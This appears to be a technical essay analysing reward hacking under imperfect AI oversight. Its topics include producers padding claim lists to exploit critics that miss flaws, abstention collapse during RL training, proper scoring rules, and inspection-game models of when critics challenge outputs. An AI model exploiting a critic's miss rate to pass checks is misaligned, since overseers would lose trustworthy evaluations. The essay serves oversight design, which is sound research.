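*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines two reward functions as a hackable pair if some change in behaviour raises the expected value of one and lowers that of the other. Going from three claims to six raises the reward under the flawed check from 2.74 to 3.72 but lowers the reward under a perfect check from 1.91 to 0.23, so the two rewards are a hackable pair.

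Padding the list helps a user who wants as many true claims as possible and doesn't mind sorting them from the false ones, because it raises the expected number of true claims from 2.5 to 3.55. The argument that padding is reward hacking depends on the user needing to rely on the whole list.

The definition is also very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a model may randomise its behaviour in any way, two reward functions that rank behaviours differently always form a hackable pair unless one of them is constant. Nearly every imperfect check therefore fails. They also show that the test is less strict when the model has only a finite set of options. In the example, if the producer can only choose a fixed number of claims from zero to six, the flawed and the perfect check rank all seven options identically until the miss rate reaches about 9%. The flawed check then starts to score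 five claims above zero, but this does no harm because three claims still score highest until the miss rate reaches 33%.

### Where the empty lists come from

Suppose the producer has a hard table on which each of its six claims has a 10% chance of being true. With a miss rate of 0.6, each claim survives with probability 0.64, just below the bar of 0.667. Six claims have an expected reward of 0.78 and an empty list earns 1, so the producer makes no claims. If an empty list earned nothing, like a rejected one, the producer would do best by making a single claim, which has an expected reward of 0.96.

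The same critic and the same reward rule thus lead to six claims on one table and none on another, as in the word game. This happens only if the bar is between 0.64 and 0.68. The bar can stay in that range because, in *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, it moved with the average number of targets in each batch, and it is 0.667 when that average is four. If two thirds of the tables resemble the first example and one third resemble the second, the producer makes six claims on each of the former and none on the latter, so the average is exactly four and the bar stays at 0.667.

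Other starting points tend to correct themselves. If every list were full, the bar would rise to one and no uncertain claim would be worth including. If nearly every list were empty, the bar would drop towards zero and almost any claim would be worth including. The adjustment therefore pushes the bar towards a level that only some tables clear. Where the claims on a table are about equally likely to survive, the result can be a mixture of full and empty lists.

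The published results don't show how many lists were empty, but this reasoning also gives a rough minimum. Let *f* be the share of lists that are full, and suppose the rest are empty. The bar then equals *f*. A full list beats an empty one only if the judge accepts it with probability above *f*⁶, so accepted lists must make up at least *f*⁷ of all outputs. They actually made up about 13%, so *f* would be at most about 75%, and at least about a quarter of the lists would have been empty. This estimate assumes that the producer had learned its best response and that it behaved in the test games as it had in training. The first assumption is doubtful because the runs had not fully converged.

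### Does a longer list hide its flaws?

We can test the explanation that a long list is harder to hit by chance. Suppose the critic picks its three critiques at random from the 4*n* possible pairs of a bad word and a target, and each false target has exactly one pair that exposes it.

If one target out of two is false, there are eight pairs and the critic finds the flaw 3/8 of the time, or 37.5%. If one target out of six is false, there are 24 pairs and the chance falls to 12.5%. So a fixed number of flaws is harder to find in a longer list. But this works only if the added targets are true, and a producer that could find six true targets would not need to hide any flaws.

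Padding usually adds flaws. Take a clue that supports three targets.

| Targets named | False targets | Possible critiques | Chance that the critic hits a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 12 | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 18.75% |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 28.4% |
| 6 | 3 | 24 | 34.3% |

Each false target makes rejection more likely, even though the critic covers a smaller share of the possible critiques. If several bad words outrank a false target, more than one critique can expose it, which raises the risk further. Dilution alone therefore cannot make padding worthwhile. If every accepted list received the same reward, the producer would stop at three.

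Dilution makes each additional false target less risky than the last. Adding the fourth target cuts the list's chance of survival to 81% of what it was, the fifth to 88% and the sixth to 92%. Against such a critic, even the linear reward favours padding, since the expected value rises from 3 with three targets to 3.94 with six. With *b* at 1.5, it rises from 3.38 to 7.48 over the same range. The growing reward makes the first false target worth the risk, and dilution makes the next two more attractive, so the producer has little reason to stop before the maximum.

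Treating the critic as random is reasonable only for the start of training. At first, random critiques let so many bad lists through that the judge's score was above the true score. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* reports that the judge's score then quickly fell below the true score. The producer could have learned to pad in that early phase, but padding could persist only if it still increased the producer's reward against a better critic.

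### Misses that come together

A critic that overlooks one false claim may well overlook the next for the same reason, such as not understanding the topic. In the extreme case, the critic misses every false claim on a list with probability *m* and otherwise catches them all, so once a list contains one false claim, further false claims add no risk. With the six claims of declining quality, *b* at 1.5 and a miss rate of only 20%, the expected rewards are 2.20 for three claims, 2.16 for four, 2.12 for five and 2.46 for six.

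When misses are correlated, the producer's best choice jumps from three claims to six once the miss rate passes about 17%, and four or five claims are never optimal. With independent misses, six claims became optimal only at 58%. Correlated misses could therefore produce full lists even with a much better critic, and the advantage of six claims over five is no longer small. They also remove the producer's reason to submit an empty list at this value of *b*. Even on the hard table, six claims earn 2.28 in expectation at a miss rate of 20%, so the producer would abstain again only if the bar rose.

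The rule of looking only one claim ahead also no longer reliably finds the best number of claims. At a miss rate of 20%, a producer using this rule would stop at three claims because a fourth would lower its payoff, even though adding three more would raise it. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives a simpler example, in which the payoffs for stopping are 1 now, 0 after one step and 2 after two steps.

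There is good evidence that AI judges share their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven model families the task of deciding how two statements relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. On 1,000 items, all nine models disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators 51 times. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The standard formula for the effective number of independent votes, with *k* judges and an average correlation of φ, is

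*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

which gives about 2.2 votes for the nine judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a weaker correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. Two of its judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 across different models.

These correlations are between different judges on the same item. The model depends on the correlation between one critic's misses on different claims in the same output, which neither paper measures. The findings are more relevant to a designer who wants to add a second critic. If two critics each miss 60% of false claims independently, both miss the same claim 36% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.39, this rises to about 45%. At either rate, in the example with independent misses across claims, the fifth and sixth claims would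 no longer pay, but the fourth still would.

### A critic that learns

The miss rate is fixed in the model. If the critic trains too, padding gives it more false claims to practise on, so the miss rate should fall. If the critic is frozen, the miss rate can rise, because the producer can learn which errors the critic overlooks.

*RLAC* (2025) trains a producer against a critic that picks the one claim in each output it judges most likely to be wrong. An external checker then verifies that claim. The producer earns 1 if the claim holds up and 0 if it doesn't, and the critic earns the reverse. An output counts as correct only if every part of it is correct, so checking the single worst claim would be enough if the critic could always find it.

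One task was to write eight-sentence biographies, with Wikipedia as the reference.

| Producer | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 62% |
| Trained against a frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 83% |
| Trained against a learning critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 82% |

Both critics removed most of the errors, and the total number of facts fell in both cases. With the frozen critic, the producer also stated fewer correct facts than before. The survival model predicts pressure toward fewer facts, because the reward for passing was always 1. This is equivalent to setting *b* to 1, so no uncertain claim raises the expected reward, and only the instruction to write eight sentences keeps the output long. The model doesn't explain why the biographies were shorter with the frozen critic than with the learning critic. *RLAC* attributes this to the producer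 learning to evade the frozen critic's fixed patterns. By the end, about 81% of the facts that the frozen critic challenged were correct, compared with about 60% for the learning critic.

A second task, writing computer programs, gave a similar result. The share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. This share also falls when the programs contain fewer bugs, so it is not simply one minus the miss rate. But a shortage of bugs doesn't explain the frozen critic's decline, because the producer trained against the learning critic ended up writing better programs. It passed 93.3% of problems on one benchmark, compared with 92.1% for the producer trained against the frozen critic.

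In the word game, the producer still wrote full lists even though the critic trained alongside it from the start. *RLAC* gave no extra reward for additional claims, whereas the word game multiplied the reward with each one, so the word game's critic needed a much lower miss rate to keep padding from raising the expected reward.

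## What happens when saying nothing is rewarded?

In the word game, the producer received a higher reward for an empty list than for a rejected one. Developers have good reason to want a similar incentive when they train models on ordinary questions, because a model that gets no reward for not answering and no penalty for errors does best by guessing.

### The case for rewarding "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute such answers partly to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A date with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while abstaining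 earns zero, so a model scores higher on average by guessing, even when the guess is very unlikely to be right.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way. The tenth uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with invented details. A model that abstains when unsure therefore scores below an otherwise identical model that guesses, and developers who train for the score will end up with a model that guesses.

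The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some national exams do, and to state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than *t* confident, the penalty for a wrong answer should be *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is one point for a confidence of 0.5, three for 0.75 (the paper mistakenly gives two) and nine for 0.9. Stating the penalty lets a single model adapt to it and do best at every penalty level. If models have to guess the penalty, those that abstain more often will score higher on some tests and those that answer more often will score higher on others.

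### When is an answer worth the risk?

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses *L*, and abstaining earns 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

on average. This is above zero when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), which is the abstention threshold. It bears the name of C. K. Chow, who published the rule for recognition systems in 1970.

Chow's threshold assumes that someone catches every wrong answer. In critique-based oversight, a wrong answer loses *L* only if the critic finds the error, and earns 1 if the critic misses it. The following extension is not in Kalai and colleagues' paper. With a miss rate of *m*, the expected reward for answering becomes

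*p* + (1 − *p*)(*m* − (1 − *m*)*L*),

and answering pays when

*p* > (*L* − *m*/(1 − *m*)) / (1 + *L*).

| Penalty *L* | *m* = 0 | *m* = 0.25 | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | always answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Once the critic's miss rate *m* reaches *L*/(1 + *L*), abstaining never has a higher expected score than guessing. This value equals Chow's threshold because the rule rewards passing the check rather than being correct, and an answer that is certainly false still passes with probability *m*. With a penalty of 1, guessing is always at least as good as abstaining if the critic misses half of all errors.

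A designer who knows the miss rate can compensate with a larger penalty. If the critic misses 60% of errors, a penalty of 4 puts the threshold back at 0.5. But if the critic later improves and misses only 20%, the same penalty raises the threshold to 0.75, and the producer withholds answers it should give.

False alarms also make a producer more cautious. If the critic rejects right answers with probability *f* and misses wrong ones with probability *m*, the new threshold is (*t* − *m*)/(1 − *f* − *m*), where *t* is Chow's threshold, as long as the critic does better than chance. With a penalty of 1, no misses and false alarms on a quarter of right answers, the producer should abstain unless it is at least 67% sure.

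### How training can silence a model that knows the answers

Someone who knew the probability of being right on each question could apply the threshold directly, but a model has to learn it through many small adjustments during training. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that these adjustments can instead produce a model that refuses nearly everything, including questions it would get right.

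Suppose a model is given 100 questions, and each correct answer earns 1, each wrong answer earns −1, and each abstention earns 0. The model has a 90% chance of being right on 20 of the questions and a 15% chance on the other 80. The best policy is to answer only the 20 easy ones, for an average reward of 0.16 per question. Answering everything averages −0.40, so a model that starts out doing that will raise its reward by becoming less willing to answer in general. It could then learn to tell the easy questions from the hard ones, but by that time it hardly ever answers, so training gives it very little information about what answering would earn.

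The mathematics treats the decision to answer as a gate. Let *v* be a number that measures the model's inclination to answer, so that the probability of answering is σ(*v*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)). Training with a KL penalty changes *v* in proportion to

σ(*v*)(1 − σ(*v*)) × [expected score for answering − β(*v* − *v*₀)],

where *v*₀ is the inclination of the reference model. The factor in front is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers once in ten thousand.

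Researchers already knew that such a factor can stall learning from rewards. Che and colleagues newly observe that it also multiplies the KL penalty, so near total abstention the penalty weakens along with the reward signal. Suppose a model began by answering 88% of questions and now answers one in ten thousand, with β at 0.01. The KL term inside the brackets is about 0.11, but the factor in front reduces it to roughly 0.00001. Even inside the brackets, an expected score of −0.40 would outweigh the 0.11. In Che and colleagues' calibration, the two forces balance only when the model answers about one question in ten trillion.

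This penalty also does little to discourage total abstention. If a model that originally abstained on 12% of questions starts abstaining on all of them, its KL divergence from the original model is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. At a β of 0.01, that lowers the reward by 0.02, while abstaining everywhere raises it by 0.40 in the example. The KL divergence measured in the opposite direction would grow without limit as the answer rate approached zero, which would stop the collapse, but standard RLHF doesn't use it.

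The collapse needs three conditions together, and removing any one of them prevents it in the class of models that the paper analyses.

1. Answering every question loses reward on average, which means that the average probability of being right is below Chow's threshold.
2. The decision to answer depends on parameters that all questions share, through an internal signal with a limited range. The lesson from hard questions then spreads to easy ones. A model with a separate setting for each question would learn the threshold correctly.
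3. Abstention is an action that the model chooses during training.

A developer could easily overlook the problem, because the average reward rises throughout training even as the model answers fewer and fewer questions. The reward climbs from a negative value towards zero, at a rate of roughly one over the training time. The model can eventually escape this pattern, but that may happen long after a normal training run would have ended.

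### How group normalisation erases the penalty

Many developers train with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of outputs for each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division is meant to put easy and hard questions on the same scale, but it also interferes with the penalty.

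Suppose seven of the eight outputs in a group abstain and one answers. If the answer is right, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, and the answer's reward normalises to +2.65. If it is wrong and the penalty is 4.5, the rewards are one −4.5 and seven 0s. The standard deviation is 4.5 times as large, so the answer's reward normalises to −2.65. For a group of size *G* with one answer, the two values are plus and minus the square root of *G* − 1, whatever the penalty. Right and wrong answers therefore carry equal weight in training, and the learned threshold moves to one half.

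With a penalty of 4.5, Chow's threshold is 0.82, so this training encourages answers with a probability between 0.5 and 0.82 of being right, even though they lose reward on average. This happens only when answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one. Once the model answers such questions more often, the penalty takes effect again and lowers the answer rate. The rate therefore settles on the order of 1/*G*, so how often the model abstains on these questions depends on the group size rather than the penalty.

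Some training methods discard groups in which every output earned the same reward and sample new groups. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't prevent the collapse. It makes each training step more effective but requires proportionally more samples, so the model collapses after the same amount of sampling.

### Two models that stopped answering

To test the mechanism, Che and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. Each output had to begin with a marker for either answering or refusing, so the researchers could measure the exact probability that the model would answer. They mixed questions the model usually got right with questions it usually got wrong, so that answering everything would lose reward. They used RLOO, the algorithm from the word game, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation,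 so that division could not have caused the collapse.

On 500 held-out questions that the smaller model could answer, its median probability of answering fell in all three runs, from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

A control run shows that the pressure to abstain came from the reward on the hard questions. The researchers removed that reward signal and left everything else the same, including the KL penalty. The median probability of answering stayed at 1.000. At the end of training, the reward gradient had a size of 108 in the control and zero in the collapsed model, where the gradient of the KL penalty was also nearly zero.

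The larger model started out more cautious, answering only 51% of the questions it could handle when it had the option to refuse. Its answer rate collapsed within ten steps too, and for about 6,000 steps it answered roughly one question in ten thousand. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900, its median probability of answering recovered to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65. This result comes from a single run.

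These tests are good evidence that the collapse can happen in a real language model, but weak evidence of how often it does. The researchers constructed the question mix to satisfy the first condition, both models belong to the same family, and each had to choose in its first word whether to answer or refuse. Nobody has tested the theory on models that can phrase a refusal freely or hedge halfway through an answer.

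### Which rewards lead to silence?

A different experiment offers a rough check of the first condition. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) fixed the reward at 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining, *r*. The threshold is then (1 + *r*)/2. They trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B with GRPO on about 8,000 questions. The runs below used multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% of these right and Qwen 67.5%.

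| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15% / 6% / 78% | 55.7% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10.3% / 41% |

Granite's initial accuracy is below the threshold in the last two rows, the only runs in the table where a model abstained on most questions. Qwen's accuracy is above the threshold in every row, though only just in the last. At the same reward of 0.3, Granite therefore abstained on every question, while Qwen still answered most of them. Neither paper makes this comparison, and the test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could be off by about ten points. But the pattern matches the prediction from Che and colleagues' first condition.

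With a reward of zero for abstaining, Granite got 15 out of every 21 attempted answers right, well above its original accuracy, so it was still choosing the easier questions. It stopped answering only when the reward was 0.3.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse, which they call the "abstention trap", when they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions. They used the standard rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. In runs with 64 questions per training step, the model soon abstained on everything. Every output in a group then earned the same reward, so the model stopped learning. They attribute the collapse to the many groups early in training that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, in which GRPO always favours abstaining.

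*KARL* replaces the fixed reward with one that depends on whether any output in the group is right. If at least one is, right answers earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions both lose 1. If none is, abstaining earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions reward only right answers, which gives the model a chance to improve before it learns to abstain. In the second, all questions use the new rule.

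The table shows the results on NaturalQuestions. The net score, which is not in the paper, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it corresponds to the standard rewards.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Llama, right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 |
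| Llama, standard rewards | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Llama, *KARL* | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen, no training | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen, right answers only | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% | −26.0 |
| Qwen, standard rewards | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| Qwen, *KARL* | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

*KARL* kept more right answers than the standard rewards for both models, but it also allowed more wrong ones. For Qwen, the standard rewards produced the better net score despite 83% abstention. Gao and colleagues rank *KARL* first because they use a reliability measure that penalizes heavy abstention more.

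The new rule also encourages models to answer when they are less likely to be right. If a model gets a question right one time in five, a group of eight answers has an 83% chance of containing a right one. When it does, the rule penalises abstention, even though the standard rewards favour abstaining on any question the model has less than an even chance of getting right. Some of the gain over the abstention trap therefore comes from accepting riskier answers.

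Training can also fail in the opposite direction, leaving a model that never abstains. When Gao and colleagues rewarded only right answers throughout the first stage, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not restore abstention because there were no abstentions left to reward. Jha and colleagues saw the same problem with open-ended mathematics. The Granite model abstained on 0.03% of problems before training and on none afterward. Showing it examples of "I don't know" first, along with a different abstention reward, raised abstention to 39% but lowered right answers to 35%, from 66% without the examples.

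*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the standard rewards and adjusts GRPO's signal for abstentions after normalisation. If a share *p̂* of the attempted answers in a group is right, it adds 1 − 2*p̂* to the signal for each abstention. This makes abstaining more attractive on hard questions and less attractive on easy ones, without moving the threshold for abstaining, because the correction is zero when half the attempts are right.

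In *TIAR*, Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 656 questions for 20 steps. For Llama, their method beat the standard rewards on 17 of 31 test datasets in F1, which combines the share of the model's abstentions that are warranted with the share of warranted abstentions that it makes. If each comparison were a coin toss, the method would win at least 17 of them about 36% of the time. The main claim, that the method gets the best result in five of six categories, holds only when the two models are pooled and ties are counted. With one training run per setting, *TIAR* offers little evidence that the method is an improvement, although the method did not cause a collapse.

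### Answer first, abstain later

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model always answers and also reports its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The system abstains only after deployment, by withholding answers whose confidence is below Chow's threshold, so the developer can change the threshold without retraining the model.

For this to work, the model must do best by reporting its true probability of being right. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. One example is the Brier score, 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected score is

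1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²,

which is highest when *c* equals *p*. The push on the report is 2(*p* − *c*). It doesn't contain the probability of answering, so it doesn't fade when the model is unsure.

The Brier score alone would create another bad incentive. A model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence averages 0.76, but a model that deliberately answers wrongly and reports zero confidence gets 1. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for right answers and prove that it must be larger than 1 for accuracy to be rewarded at every level of ability. They use a reward of 2, which raises the first model's average to 1.56 and leaves the second's at 1.

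In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions answered at deployment rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The average squared error of the confidence estimates fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the larger model ended with 98% of questions answered, 94% accuracy and an average squared error of 0.05. The researchers used a small trained predictor to read confidence from the model's internal state, and did not test confidence stated in words.

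According to MIT News, a related method called RLCR trains models to state their confidence. Choosing the candidate answer with the highest stated confidence improved accuracy. Standard training, by contrast, made models more capable but also more overconfident.

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, apply the threshold while the model is still writing. Their predictor reads the model's internal state after each word or word fragment and estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. They train it with cross-entropy, another proper scoring rule, and stop the output once the estimate falls below a chosen value. The model Phi-3 answered 16% of olympiad mathematics problems correctly. When the system withheld 90% of its answers, 64% of the rest were right, compared with 34% for other ways of choosing what to withhold. This approach can't cause an abstention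 collapse because it doesn't change the language model.

### A critic in place of the answer key

All of these training experiments relied on known correct answers. Che and colleagues graded outputs with a program, Jha and colleagues compared outputs with labels, and Davidov and colleagues used problems with checkable solutions. *KARL* and *TIAR* used language models as judges but gave them the correct answers. Those judges can still make mistakes, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, and Kalai and colleagues warn that model graders sometimes accept a wrong bluff. None of the experiments used a critic that had to find flaws without an answer key, or measured how the flaws such a critic missed would affect abstention.

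A proper scoring rule trains the model to predict the verdict it receives, so with such a critic its reported confidence would approach the chance that the answer passes the check, not the chance that it is correct. In the earlier example of an even chance and a 60% miss rate, the model would learn to report 0.8 instead of 0.5. A developer who knows the miss rate *m* can convert a report *c* back to the true probability as (*c* − *m*)/(1 − *m*), but the result is sensitive to errors in *m*. If the developer believes that the miss rate is 50%, the same report converts to 0.6. It would be safer to base the correction on a small set of expert-checked answers, provided that they resemble the answers the model gives after deployment.

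The critic's misses also affect whether the collapse happens. In the earlier example with 100 questions, the average chance of being right is 30%, so answering everything loses reward against a perfect critic. If the critic misses more than about 29% of errors, more than half of the answers pass and answering everything gains reward. The first condition for collapse then no longer holds, and the producer has an incentive to keep guessing. A critic that trains alongside the producer could start above that miss rate and later fall below it. By then the producer would have learned to answer everything, which is the state where the collapse in Che and colleagues' analysis begins.

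## When does it pay a critic to stay silent?

The critic in the word game had to submit three critiques of every list, even when it had found nothing wrong. Most critics can let an output through without comment. Any flaw in that output then goes unreported, so the miss rate depends partly on the critic's reward for speaking. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice as an inspection game, in which one party decides whether to check and the other decides whether to break the rules. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) traces such models to arms-control studies of the early 1960s.

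### What a critic earns by speaking

In the basic version, the producer's output is either sound or flawed, and the critic either challenges it or stays silent. A silent critic earns nothing. If the critic challenges, the output goes to a judge who always rules correctly, and the critic earns a catch reward if the output was flawed or receives a false-alarm penalty if it was sound. Every challenge also carries an audit penalty, which represents computing time and the judge's attention.

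Let *a* be the aligned share, meaning the share of outputs that are sound. A challenge then earns, on average,

(1 − *a*) × catch − *a* × false-alarm cost − audit cost,

which is the same as

catch − audit cost − *a* × (catch + false-alarm cost).

This is the critic's margin. Speaking pays as long as it is positive, and it reaches zero when

*a* = (catch − audit cost) / (catch + false-alarm cost).

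Suppose a critic earns 1 for catching a flaw, loses 0.1 per challenge for the audit, and loses another 0.5 if the challenge is a false alarm. Challenging breaks even when the share of sound outputs is 0.9/1.5, or 60%. A challenge gains 0.3 on average if 40% of outputs are sound and loses 0.3 if 80% are. Raising the false-alarm penalty to 1 lowers the break-even share to 0.9/2, or 45%, so the critic falls silent while more than half of the outputs are still flawed.

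In the basic model, the critic decides whether to speak without reading the output, but the same arithmetic works for a critic that reads it first. That critic should speak when its estimate of the chance of a flaw exceeds its abstention threshold, which is 40%, or 55% with the higher false-alarm penalty.

### Why harsher punishment can mean less checking

The producer earns more when its output passes than when the critic exposes a flaw, and the difference is its reward gap. Agarwal and colleagues assume that a flawed output also brings some extra gain, for example because ordinary training favours a plausible guess over an admission of ignorance. If the critic challenges a share *p* of outputs, a flawed one loses *p* times the gap on average. The producer breaks even when

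*p* = gain from misbehaving / reward gap.

With a gain of 0.3 and a gap of 1.5, that is 20%.

When nearly all outputs are sound, challenges lose reward, so training makes the critic challenge less often. Flawed outputs then start to pass, so training makes the producer write more of them, until challenges earn reward again and the critic challenges more often. The only combination where neither side gains by changing its behavior is 60% sound outputs and a 20% challenge rate, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium.

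The challenge rate depends only on the producer's payoffs, so if a designer doubles the producer's reward gap to 3, the rate halves to 10%. Harsher punishment makes each challenge a stronger deterrent, so fewer are enough to keep the producer indifferent. The aligned share stays at 60% because it depends only on the critic's payoffs, and flawed outputs that nobody challenges rise from 32% of all outputs to 36%. To get more sound outputs, the designer has to change the critic's rewards instead. A catch reward of 2 would raise the aligned share to 76%.

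Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, made this argument about criminals and the police, and Agarwal and colleagues don't claim it is new. But it depends on the two parties having separate payoffs. In Avenhaus's example of ticket checks on Munich's public transport, the operator pays for the checks and also collects the fines. At equilibrium, the share of passengers it checks equals the fare divided by the fine, and the share who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a fare of 3, a fine of 30 and a cost of 1.50 per check, the operator checks 10% of passengers and 5% dodge the fare. Doubling the fine to 60 halves both figures. The mathematics experiment in which the critic earned whatever the producer lost is closer to this case, because a harsher penalty for the producer would also have increased the critic's reward for each catch.

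People's behavior only partly matches the theory. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, divided 196 participants into inspectees, who could steal money from each other, and inspectors, who could pay to catch them. Higher punishment reduced inspection, as predicted, but it also reduced theft. In a second experiment with 200 participants, *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015), higher rewards for inspectors reduced theft, as predicted, but also increased inspection, which the equilibrium rules out. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt Tsebelis's game with payoffs from empirical studies and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all.

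Trained models may depart from the equilibrium too. Agarwal and colleagues note that it is generally unstable, so models that learn in small steps may circle it without settling. The formulas are more useful for showing the direction of a reward's effect than for predicting a final rate.

### Who moves first

So far, neither side could commit in advance. Avenhaus also analyses an arms inspector who always verifies and credibly announces how sensitive the test will be, including how many false alarms it will raise. Full compliance is an equilibrium with this announcement, whereas the inspected state violates the treaty some of the time without it. In *Recursive inspection games*, von Stengel (2016) reports a similar result for an inspector with a limited number of inspections. The inspector commits to the same random schedule it would have used without commitment, and the other side complies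 as long as inspections remain.

In the running example, a fixed rule of challenging 21% of outputs makes every flawed output a losing choice. Harsher punishment now helps, because if the designer doubles the gap, they can cut the rate to 11% without encouraging more flaws.

Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, also lets the inspector move first and finds that stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more violations. The payoffs above suggest how this could happen. If a critic could commit to challenging just over 20% of outputs, the producer would avoid flaws, and the critic would lose about 0.12 per output on false alarms and audit costs. If it committed to just under 20%, every output would be flawed and the critic would earn about 0.18 per output. A critic rewarded only for catches does best by challenging rarely enough that the producer keeps making flaws,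 and a larger catch reward strengthens this incentive. Avenhaus's inspector lacks this incentive because it loses from a violation even when it detects one.

It therefore matters who commits to a challenge rate and what that party's payoff is. A critic in training can't commit to one, because every update may change its rate, but the designer can.

### When the check itself misses flaws

In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues drop the assumption of a perfect judge. The critic still only decides whether to send the output to the judge, so the misses are in the judge's verdict. They also allow for honest error. With probability ε, an output turns out the opposite of what the producer was aiming for. Deterrence then requires

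*p* × (1 − 2ε) × (hit rate − false-alarm rate) × reward gap > gain from misbehaving,

where the hit rate is one minus the miss rate and the false-alarm rate is the chance that the judge condemns a sound output. Since *p* cannot exceed one, no amount of checking deters the producer if

(1 − 2ε) × (hit rate − false-alarm rate) ≤ gain / reward gap.

In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.2. If the judge's only errors are missed flaws, deterrence becomes impossible at a miss rate of 80%. If the judge also condemns 10% of sound outputs and the producer errs 10% of the time, the limit falls to 65%. If the critic has to find the flaw and the judge only confirms it, the critic's misses affect the producer in the same way as the judge's.

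Avenhaus derives a similar limit for a producer that gains *d* from an undetected violation and loses *b* from a detected one. Checking deters violations only if the miss rate is below *b*/(*b* + *d*). When *d* is 1, this is the miss rate above which a producer never does better by abstaining than by guessing.

The judge's misses also reduce the critic's incentive to challenge outputs. In the appendix, the critic's reward depends on the judge's verdict, so the critic receives the false-alarm penalty when it challenges a flawed output and the judge misses the flaw. The table applies the formulas to the running example, assuming that the judge raises no false alarms and the producer makes no honest errors.

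| Miss rate | Challenge rate needed to deter | Aligned share at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 27% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0% |

Above a miss rate of 60%, the critic does best by staying silent, even if every output is flawed. Checking could still deter the producer at miss rates up to 80%, but the critic has no incentive to check. A larger penalty for the producer would not help, because the critic's reward doesn't depend on it.

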